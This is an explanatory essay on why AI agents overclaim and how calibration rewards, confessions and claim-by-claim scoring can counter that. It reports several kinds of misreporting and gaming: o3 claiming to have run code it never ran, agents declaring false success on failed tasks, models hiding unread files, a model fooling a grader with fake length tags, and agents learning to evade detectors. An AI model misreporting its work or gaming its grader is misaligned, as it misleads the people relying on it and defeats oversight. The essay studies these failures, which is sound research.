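*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank. They prove that under this kind of grading, "I don't know" is never the best answer, whatever the test-taker believes.

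They also checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, where an agent's code either passes the tests or fails. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer containing false statements. If two models know the same things, the one that guesses when unsure will score higher on most of these benchmarks. Developers want high scores, so they have a reason to keep training methods that encourage guessing.

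In the sign-up page example, subscriptions had a 70% chance of rising for any reason. If the grader scores this the same way, giving a point for correctly stating whether they rose, "subscriptions will rise" earns 0.70 points on average and "effect not measured" earns nothing. "There is a 70% chance of a rise" is the most accurate of the three, but it probably earns nothing either because it is neither right nor wrong.

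The agent would also get credit for growth that had nothing to do with its work, since the redesign had only a 32% chance of contributing. If the grader used a randomised test to find out whether the redesign had helped, the best answer would be "the redesign won't help", which would be right 68% of the time. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards certainty but not always optimism, though a grader who prefers good news rewards optimism too.

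Kalai and colleagues trace some false statements to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. But a pretrained model can still be well calibrated. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

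The argument shows that common tests give models an incentive to guess, but it doesn't establish how much of any particular model's overconfidence comes from that incentive. It also concerns questions with a definite answer, whereas graders of long reports often award points for many qualities. Such a grader could reward an agent for clearly stating what it doesn't know, but only if the developer makes that one of the criteria.

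### Why did o3 claim things it hadn't done?

Before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Transluce found that the model often falsely claimed to have taken actions, such as running code when it had no tool for doing so. In one case, according to a summary on SegmentFault, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied over the results.

OpenAI could not at first fully explain even a simpler problem, which was why o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1. On a set of questions about people, o3's hallucination rate was 33% and o1's was 16%, although o3 also answered more questions correctly. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that finding the cause would take more research.

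OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later suggested why models give deceptive answers, including answers that misrepresent what they have done. Models may learn some of this behaviour in pretraining, but reinforcement learning can strengthen it. A model that sounds overconfident, cheats or tricks a fallible grader will sometimes get a high score, and training then makes it more likely to do it again. On this account, o3 claimed to have run code because such claims had received high scores in training.

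OpenAI tried to train this behaviour out of GPT-5. According to the think tank AEI, a monitor that read the models' reasoning found deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model. The lower rate fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the two models differed in many other ways.

o3 could also have learned to make false claims even if no grader rewarded one. Suppose it usually had a code tool in training, and its tasks were easy enough that it usually ran the code successfully. "I ran the code and got 42" would then nearly always have been true. The model could have learned that good answers contain such sentences, without learning to write them only after running code. It would then still write them when it had a harder task or no tool.

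Other AI systems have made this kind of mistake. Højmark and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was accurate, but pursuing either goal earned it throughout training.

This explanation better accounts for the MacBook claim. Few graders would believe that a language model owns a laptop, so the claim probably didn't earn extra points. But the explanation doesn't account for why a late version of o3 broke its promises much more often when it thought the grader wanted the task completed, since an automatic habit shouldn't depend on what the model believes about its grader.

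Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | If graders rewarded false claims | If claiming and doing merely coincided |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of false claims in the training records | Higher than honest reports on the same tasks | No higher, or almost no false claims to score |
| A model trained only on tasks it can do, then tested on harder ones | Few false claims | Many false claims |
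| The same model after further training on impossible tasks, with a grader who reads only the report | Many more false claims | Little change |
| A change in what the model believes about its grader | May change how often it makes false claims | No change |

If a model responds to beliefs about its grader in the last test, it has learned more than a habit. A lack of response doesn't rule out training as the cause, because the model may still have acquired its habit from wrongly awarded points.

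Both explanations predict more false claims on hard tasks, so finding a higher rate there would not show which is right. Smyth and colleagues note that METR has reported more cheating on its hardest tasks, but a model may cheat there because graders miss more cheating, or because its usual claims are less often true.

OpenAI holds o3's training records, which would provide the most direct evidence. Other experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible, since graders sometimes reward false claims and o3 became more sensitive to its grader during training. But both causes could have contributed. A model might first learn to write "I ran the code" when it is true, then keep writing it on harder tasks when it is false because the grader doesn't detect the difference.

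What a developer should change depends on the cause. If o3's claims came only from easy training tasks, it might be enough to add tasks the model can't complete and have a grader check the trace. But the grader couldn't use the trace to verify a claim like "subscriptions should rise", and would still have to decide how many points to give for "effect on subscriptions not measured".

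## How can a model be trained to match its claims to its evidence?

A grader can ask the agent for a probability and score it once the outcome is known, instead of deciding how many points a sentence like "effect on subscriptions not measured" deserves.

### Why the honest probability earns the most

Suppose the agent reports a probability p that the redesign raises subscriptions, and a randomised test later shows that it did (y = 1) or didn't (y = 0). The developer gives a reward of

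1 − (p − y)²

which is 1 minus the Brier score of a single forecast. If the agent actually believes the probability is q, its expected reward is

q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)(1 − p²) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) reflects how uncertain the outcome is, and the agent can't change it by choosing a different number. The last term is zero when p = q, so the agent earns the most by reporting what it believes. If it believes the redesign has a 32% chance of working, the rewards are:

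| Reported probability | If the redesign works | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

When the true chance is 32%, reporting 90% raises the agent's average penalty by 0.34 compared with reporting 32%, while a noncommittal 50% raises it by only 0.03. The increase depends on how far the report is from the true chance, whether it is too high or too low. If the chance were 85%, reporting 50% would add 0.12 and reporting 90% would add almost nothing.

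Forecasting 50% every time is also safe, because it earns 0.75 whatever happens. Of the three forecasters who predicted the results of eight redesigns, Sorting would average 0.81 under this reward, Flat 0.75 and Inflated 0.70. Training on this reward would strongly discourage inflated forecasts, but only weakly encourage forecasts that separate good redesigns from bad ones.

### Rewarding the work as well as the forecast

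An agent that earns points only for its forecast could easily cheat by breaking the sign-up form and reporting a 0% chance of success, which would earn it the full reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

y − (p − y)²

where y is now 1 if the model's answer is right. A model that honestly reports its chance q of being right earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. This rises with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and an honest probability with it.

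The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with the Brier part alone, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets. They also tried doubling the Brier penalty. An honest answer then earns q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below 50%, so on hard questions the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence.

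Doubling the penalty cut accuracy on a set of reading questions with some of the source text missing, from 20.3% to 9.6% on the hardest questions and from 63.2% to 53.0% on the easiest. The model stopped solving any problems in one maths set, while its accuracy on another hardly changed. With the original weights, accuracy mostly stayed close to that of a model trained for correctness alone.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model sometimes had to guess. They trained another version on maths problems.

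| Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

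Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it wrote no analysis.

Calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. A forecast about a company's subscriptions differs from HotpotQA much more than those six datasets do.

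### What the reward means for a decision

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets the RLCR reward in terms of a hypothetical buyer's profit. A principal can pay a price t for something worth 1 if the agent's work succeeds and 0 if it fails. The principal buys whenever the agent's stated probability of success is at least t. Averaged over all prices from 0 to 1, the principal's profit is half the RLCR reward.

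The company's $50,000 advertising offer was such a purchase at a price of 0.42, and the email campaign was another at 0.10. Training on this reward therefore suits an agent that doesn't know which decisions will depend on its report.

Some principals would rather have an agent understate its confidence than overstate it. One of the schemes that Tan and colleagues tested gives a model that reports confidence p a reward of p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. The model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence, but it loses more by overclaiming than by underclaiming. If it believes it has a 60% chance of being right, it loses 0.25 on average by reporting 90% and only 0.08 by reporting 30%. Under the Brier reward, it would lose 0.09 in either case.

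Models trained on schemes of this kind were generally less overconfident. On one maths dataset, however, the model solved 33% of the easiest problems after training with this scheme, compared with 53% after training for correctness alone.

### When the stated confidence doesn't move

A model can fail to learn from a good reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on an RLCR-style reward. Over 437 training steps, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. These runs were only lightly tuned, so better settings might have worked.

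A possible reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model already tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model trained this way learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If the sign-up agent always says "90%", it never gets the higher reward it would earn for saying "32%".

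The developer can first show the model examples of well-expressed doubt. Damani and colleagues did this with 500 examples before training their model on maths. Calibration error on maths fell further, to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

### Predicting the outcome of a whole task

All these models answered a question and were graded immediately, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to state at every step the chance that the whole attempt would succeed.

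The live training works like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At each step it writes an action and a confidence c.
2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and every step in the attempt takes that result as its label.
3. Each step earns 1 − (c − Y)², with small extra rewards for correct formatting and for the spread of the confidences.
4. Training compares each attempt with its group's average, on both success and the step rewards, and strengthens whatever did better.

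The main live test used a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. It included one training run for each of four versions of the reward.

An agent's confidence can predict success even when it reflects little insight into the attempt. Some tasks are easier than others, and failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step usually belongs to a failure. In an earlier experiment on recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in three environments, compared with 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 for the trained agent's confidence.

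Hathidara therefore measured AUROC in several ways. One compares tasks with each other. Another compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in task difficulty, and a stricter version compares them only at the same step. Using only the first three steps also removes most of the advantage of knowing how long an attempt has lasted.

| Measure on ALFWorld | Before training | After training |
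|---|---|---|
| AUROC, first three steps, everything pooled | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first three steps, between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| AUROC, first three steps, between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56–66% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19–20% |

A control agent that got only the formatting reward stayed at a pooled AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.43, so the improvement came from the forecast reward.

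Much of the large drop in calibration error came from learning the base rate. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, toward the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. The agent also got better at recognising early which tasks it would fail. Before training, its most likely confidence at the first step was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks in a small test. After training, its first-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70.

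The agent did not detectably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which was the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. In TextWorld, a collection of text-based games, it improved in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full game.

Learning even the base rate would help the sign-up agent. Most redesigns fail, and an agent that had learned this from hundreds of results would stop predicting growth every time. But ALFWorld gives the result as soon as the attempt ends, while the company has to wait a quarter.

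### Training on tasks that can't be done

After o3, OpenAI also trained its models to admit failure. For GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI built tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. There were three kinds:

- Coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access or far too much work.
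- Questions that needed a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors.
- Requests with something essential missing, such as a question about an image that wasn't there.

OpenAI then compared how often the two models gave deceptive answers:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
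| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that often have no proper answer, the rate at which the model recognised such questions rose only from 44% to 53%. What the model learns may also depend on the details of the test, since Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often concealed a broken file-reading tool.

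About a year later, the three GPT-5.6 models did badly on OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents admit to leaving files unread. Smyth and colleagues found that the models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews and falsely claimed a full review in 48.4%. The other companies' models gave misleading reports in about 75% of theirs.

This shows that OpenAI's training, up to and including GPT-5.6, had not produced agents that reliably disclose unfinished work. It doesn't show that training on impossible tasks is useless, because the rate might have been even higher without it, and there was no GPT-5.6 without such training to compare with. Smyth and colleagues also did not test what caused the behaviour.

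A model might learn to admit that it couldn't do something, such as use a broken browser, without learning to admit that it chose not to do something. An agent in OverclaimBench has to make the second kind of admission, because it could have read every file.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will be enough, because all of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) puts pressure on a model to make its work look finished. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that standard safety training removed a model's misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not when it worked as an agent.

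A developer could still adapt the idea to downstream outcomes. The agent would get a task such as "raise subscriptions and confirm that they rose", with no access to billing, and earn points for reporting that it has no subscription figures. But if the data were always missing, the agent would learn to report that in every case. Some tasks should therefore include the billing data, so that the agent can earn the points only by checking what data it has.

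### A separate channel for honesty

The final report has to serve several goals at once, and a grader who prefers good news may mark it down for being frank. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate honesty from the other goals. After giving its main answer, the model receives a request for a "confession", in which it lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it achieved each item, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

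Another model grades the confession for honesty alone. Admitting to a cheat raises the confession's reward without lowering the main answer's, so training gives the model no incentive to hide the cheat in its confession.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5's reasoning model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's wording, that appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. So if the model had misbehaved half the time, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour.

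Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth in a confession is usually easier than fooling its grader, even though that grader can make mistakes too. Suppose a hard programming task gives the model a 10% chance of passing honestly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. Cheating then earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the grader will probably accept that, so confessing earns more reward than lying.

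One test of this used a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the grader. The same grader also scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

Confession training also doesn't need labels showing whether the model broke a rule, so a developer can use it on ordinary training tasks.

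But a model can confess only the mistakes it has detected. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed failures happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. In the earlier tests of coding agents, the reviewers often judged a faulty patch to be sound, so a confession would have omitted the fault. An "all clear" is also harder to check than an admission, because the grader has to look for every possible fault instead of confirming one.

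The sign-up agent's confession could reveal that it skipped a payment test or had no evidence for "already driving growth", but not that an 80% estimate the agent honestly held should have been 32%. Confessions also leave the incentives for the main report unchanged, so a company would have to ask for the confession and read it.

### When the outcome comes late or never

To train the forecast itself, the developer needs something to score it against. There are several candidates.

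| Method | What the forecast is scored against | When the score is available |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The real outcome | After weeks or months |
| Estimated labels | A prediction based on early proxies | After days or weeks |
| Simulated business | The simulator's result | Immediately |
| Peer prediction | Another agent's report | Immediately |
| Fit to the evidence | The trace | Immediately |

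*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on predictions about the next day once the outcomes are known. Every evening, the system gives an agent 500 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The agent searches the web and states a probability for each. The system stores the whole attempt, looks up the answers the following evening and trains the agent on its negative Brier score. After eight days, three small models had generally become more accurate and better calibrated.

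The system discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions because it could not find answers in time. That still left over 300 results a day, whereas a company might get 20 a year from its redesigns. A developer could pool results from many companies if they agreed to share them, but it would have to check for missing results. If companies with failed redesigns were less likely to share, the agent would learn a base rate of success that was too high.

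FutureWorld can also safely reward forecasts alone, because the agent can't change the weather in Dallas. The sign-up agent can affect subscriptions, so it needs a reward for good work as well.

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by training the model on old questions whose answers are already known. Han and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model learned from more than 110,000 past events on the prediction market Polymarket. Past A/B tests could also be used, and they would show whether each change had caused an improvement. But the agent would be practising on other people's redesigns, and it must not have seen the test results during its earlier training.

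**Estimating the label.** A surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from early measures, could provide a label within weeks. But the agent maximizes its expected Brier reward by predicting that label, including any errors in it. If the index gives redesigns like this one a 57% chance of success on average when the true figure is 32%, the agent will learn to report 57%.

The problem gets worse if the agent's reward for good work also depends on the index, because the agent could then earn points by raising clicks without raising subscriptions. The developer would need to follow some randomised tests to the end and correct the index regularly.

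In a simulated company, the agent could redesign a page and write its report before the program revealed the next quarter's sales. The program could also run the same quarter with the old page and again with the new one, providing the comparison that Holland showed nobody can observe in real life.

The agent would learn how the simulated customers behave, and real customers may behave differently. Suppose half of all redesigns work in the simulation and the click rates are the same as before. The correct forecast in the simulation after a rise in clicks is then 73%. If the agent also said 73% at a real company where the chance was 32%, it would score 0.62 on average, less than the 0.75 it would get by always saying 50%. This is a serious worry because a large share of Hathidara's calibration gain came from the base rate.

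**Comparing agents with each other.** In peer prediction, the grader scores an agent's report by how well it predicts another agent's report. Suppose one agent looks for a rise in clicks and another for longer visits. As before, each sign appears 80% of the time if the redesign works and 30% of the time if it doesn't, and the two signs are independent given whether it works. If the first agent reports a rise, the grader calculates a 46% chance that the second will report longer visits. If the first reports no rise, the chance is 32%. The grader then uses the Brier reward to score that probability against the second agent's actual report.

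If the second agent is honest and the first has seen a rise, saying so earns 0.75 on average and denying it earns 0.73. But the agents could also ignore the evidence:

| What both agents do | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Report what they saw | 0.77 |
| Always report a rise | 0.71 |
| Always report no rise | 0.90 |

Both agents get the highest reward by always reporting no rise, and neither can gain by changing its report alone. More elaborate versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, which removes this advantage. These versions still can't correct a mistake that both agents share, and copies of the same model probably share many.

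**Rewarding the fit between claim and evidence.** The developer can also score a report only on whether it follows from the record, regardless of the outcome. Yang and colleagues propose comparing an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report on the same work. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the faithful one should get full credit for reporting. The feedback should identify the claim, what is wrong with it and the record that settles it. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of those places it had only imported the tooltip code.

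*Agent-BRACE* (2026) uses a related reward, in which a model judge checks an agent's stated beliefs and its certainty about them against the state of its environment. This works as long as the environment contains the answer.

For the sign-up agent, such a grader could reject "already driving growth". It could also reject "the tests seemed to pass", since the log shows they passed. It could check that a 15% base rate and the stated click rates give 32%, and that the agent labelled its guesses. It couldn't check whether 15% was the right base rate for this company, so the developer would still need real outcomes, perhaps from old A/B tests, to train that part of the forecast.

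Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. An agent might, for instance, learn to write vague sentences that no record can contradict. They also note that nobody has yet tested whether this feedback makes reports more faithful without making the agent worse at its task.

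## How can overclaiming and underclaiming be measured?

To find out whether training has made an agent's reports more faithful, a developer has to score reports written before and after the training. The scoring has to cover more than false statements, because an agent can also mislead with true ones or express doubt about something it has checked.

### Scoring a report claim by claim

A scorer can work through a report in four steps:

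1. Split the report into single claims. "All tests pass, and the new page will raise subscriptions" contains two.
2. Sort the claims by kind (done, checked, expected or caused), since each kind needs different evidence.
3. Look in the trace for the evidence behind each claim, such as a test run for "all tests pass", and note where there is none.
4. Compare the strength of the claim with the strength of the evidence. Let d be the probability a reader would give the claim after reading the report, and e the probability the evidence supports. If d is well above e, the agent is overclaiming. If d is well below e, it is underclaiming.

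This resembles Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score, except that the evidence takes the place of the model's own confidence.

Here are some sentences about the sign-up page, with invented values for d:

| Sentence | Kind | Evidence | d | e | d − e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Checked | A full test run on the live page | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| "The tests seemed to pass." | Checked | The same test run | 0.65 | 0.97 | −0.32 |
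| "The new page will raise paid subscriptions." | Expected and caused | A week of clicks and a borrowed base rate | 0.95 | 0.32 | +0.63 |
| "There is about a one in three chance that it will." | Expected and caused | The same clicks and base rate | 0.33 | 0.32 | +0.01 |

The scorer should total overclaims and underclaims separately. Otherwise, needless doubt about the tests could cancel out a false promise about subscriptions.

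An agent can also lower its overclaiming rate by adding accurate claims. If 2 of the 6 claims in a report are overclaims, the rate is 33%. If the agent adds 14 accurate claims about files it edited, the rate falls to 10%, but the company is just as misled about subscriptions. Evaluators should therefore score claims about the goal separately.

To find what the agent left out, the scorer has to start from the request, because splitting a report into claims only covers what the agent included. The scorer lists what the principal needs to know, such as whether anyone has seen subscription figures, and checks whether the report covers each item.

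The rate of false completion claims also depends on the denominator. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, and two blind reviewers labelled the agents' final summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from runs that had missed a required outcome, so 32% of these claims were false. A company that has just received a claim of completion needs this rate. A developer studying how agents behave after falling short would instead divide the 233 false claims by all 1,053 incomplete runs, which gives 22%.

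### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

Finding the evidence for each claim is slow when a session contains hundreds of tool calls. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that organises the record for a human reviewer.

LEDGER runs alongside the agent and copies the session log. Fixed rules divide the log into records of messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into units of work, groups the units into phases such as inspection or validation, and adds labelled links between them. For example, a link can show that a command produced a file, that a test checked it, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the final report and follow the links back to the original records.

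In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits certain points in order. The agent looked at how similar functions handle missing points only after its first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and wrote another test for it. The final report mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which test had covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much of the claim the tests supported.

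The fixed rules make the records dependable, but the language model can group them wrongly or add an incorrect link. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to auditing, and they do not report how often its links are correct.

A "supports" link also doesn't show how strong the support is. On the sign-up page, the software might reasonably link the rise in clicks to "subscriptions will rise", but the reviewer would still need the base rate and the click rates to see that the evidence supports only a 32% chance. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) applies a similar idea to written texts and adds an adjudicator. The adjudicator reads each claim with its evidence, assigns one label to the relation between them, and tells the author what to review.

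### Keeping track of what the agent has verified

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, compared evidence and belief throughout a task. They gave search agents 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three separate conditions. For each possible answer and each condition, an evaluator model kept two records:

- **Evidence:** the search results satisfy the condition, refute it, or leave it unknown.
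- **Belief:** the agent's reasoning affirms the condition, denies it, or doesn't address it.

An answer is "underverified" if the evidence refutes any condition or leaves it unknown, even if the answer is correct. In the paper's example, an agent settles on the singer Drake after confirming only one condition. It asserts the second without evidence, overlooks a search result that refutes the third, and never considers the fourth. Some agents also repeat fruitless searches before stopping.

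The agents trained to search underverified between 52% and 95% of their answers. The best of these agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 57% of the questions correctly, but about a third of those correct answers were underverified. They would have received full credit if only the answers had been marked.

Three human annotators' majority verdicts agreed with the evaluator on every underverified answer they checked, and individual verdicts agreed 93% of the time.

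The researchers then showed agents the evidence record while they worked. With the larger of two open-weight models, this cut underverified answers from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%. Making the same agent search for longer also cut underverified answers, to 52.9%, but accuracy rose only to 41.3%, and the agent needed about 70 turns instead of 42. The record helped Tongyi DeepResearch much less, reducing its underverified answers from 52.1% to 51.4%.

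These rates measure how well agents verify their answers, which differs from how honestly they report. An agent that wrote "probably Drake, but I couldn't confirm the last condition" would still count as underverified. To measure overclaiming, a scorer would replace the agent's belief in the grid with what it writes in the final report. The scorer could then also identify underclaiming, where the evidence satisfies a condition but the report still expresses doubt.

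For the sign-up agent, such a record could list "tests pass: satisfied" and "subscriptions rose: unknown". The agent could consult it when writing the report, but more searching would not change the second entry before the quarter ends.

### How often do agents claim success after failing?

In the largest of these studies, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani looked for "false success", where an agent reports that it completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent might confirm a $686 refund that isn't in the database.

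Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service in which software compares the final database with the correct one. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, and 1,730 of those runs had failed. Advani then used a list of phrases to sort the agents' closing messages. "Has been processed" counted as a claim of success and "I'm unable to" as an honest failure, while messages with both kinds of phrase or neither were labeled unclear. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

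The other data came from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for shopping, payments and music. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. All 1,879 runs in the study are failures.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
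| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Personal apps (AppWorld) | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | – |

The telecom figure may be so low because the simulated customer can check the result too. But telecom was the only setting where this was true, and it also differed from the rest in other ways.

The rates also varied by model. On tau2-bench, false success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it used that reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

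On AppWorld, agents that failed a task recorded success more often on easy tasks (88%) than on the hardest ones (70%). The AppWorld rates come from older models such as GPT-4o and exclude two agent designs that always record "success" when they finish, as well as runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything.

### Why did the judges miss it?

Many developers have a language model read an agent's trace and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models in this role, asking them to tell false successes from real ones on tau2-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with every type of prompt:

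| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.58 |
| The run without the agent's closing message | 0.64 |
| The whole run and a checklist | 0.58 |
| Only user requests, tool calls and results | 0.61 |
| The whole run, to review turn by turn | 0.59 |
| The whole run and the full task specification | 0.63 |

None of the setups passed 0.65. The specification listed the expected actions, so a lack of information doesn't explain the result.

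Confident wording seems to be part of the explanation. Three of the judges rated false successes as more complete than honest failures, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though both groups had failed. If such a judge were used in training, it would reward false claims.

Advani got better results with a much simpler method, a small statistical classifier trained on the words and word pairs in each closing message. It distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks not used in training. Words in those messages also partly determined the labels, so the classifier could have been relearning the phrase list. However, in a separate check it did almost as well when it was given the rest of the run without the closing message (0.92, compared with 0.93).

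The classifier learned vocabulary specific to the kind of work it was trained on. It scored only about 0.67 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, and a simpler version scored 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new setting, the simpler version improved to 0.83.

The study also reports that if a company flagged 10% of runs for review, the classifier would catch 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is misleading because the two seem to have been tested on runs with very different rates of false success. Of the runs each flagged, 50% were false successes for the classifier and 58% for the judge. Combined with the catch rates, this implies that false successes made up about 7% of all the classifier's runs but about 45% of the judge's. At a 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only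 about 22% of false successes. The AUROC figures don't depend on this rate and still favour the classifier.

On AppWorld, a classifier that saw only the order of the agent's actions distinguished false successes from honest failures with an AUROC of 0.95. Agents that falsely reported success had typically read data repeatedly, such as lists of payment cards or past transactions, without changing anything, while agents that honestly reported failure had often tried the same change several times, such as placing an order. The action sequence can reveal this difference however confidently the agent writes.

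But the 0.95 only shows that the classifier could separate failed runs in which the agent recorded "success" from failed runs in which it recorded "fail", which anyone could look up in the database. The data contained no real successes, so the result doesn't show that an agent's actions can reveal whether its claim of success is true. The judges' best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld has a similar problem. They had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no, so a perfect judge would have rated every run the same and scored 0.5.

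The tau2-bench result is the more reliable one, although newer judges may do better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result suggests that developers shouldn't ask a judge to guess whether a confident account is true. Software can establish the facts first, and the judge can then compare the report with them. In OverclaimBench, for example, the judge received a list of the files the agent had not touched.

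### Why both errors must count

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and succeeds at all of them. In 40, the trace contains proof of success, such as a final database check. In the other 60, it contains no evidence either way. The agent should claim success in the 40 and report the outcome of the other 60 as unknown.

| Agent | Fails to claim success, of the 40 with proof | Claims success, of the 60 without | Average error |
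|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims success | 0 (0%) | 60 (100%) | 50% |
| Never claims success | 40 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 50% |
| Mostly follows the evidence | 2 (5%) | 6 (10%) | 7.5% |

A test that compared claims with the truth would give the first agent a perfect score, because every task succeeded. The second agent would get a perfect score if the test counted only unsupported claims, even though that agent is useless to a company that wants to know which jobs are finished. The average gives neither agent a perfect score.

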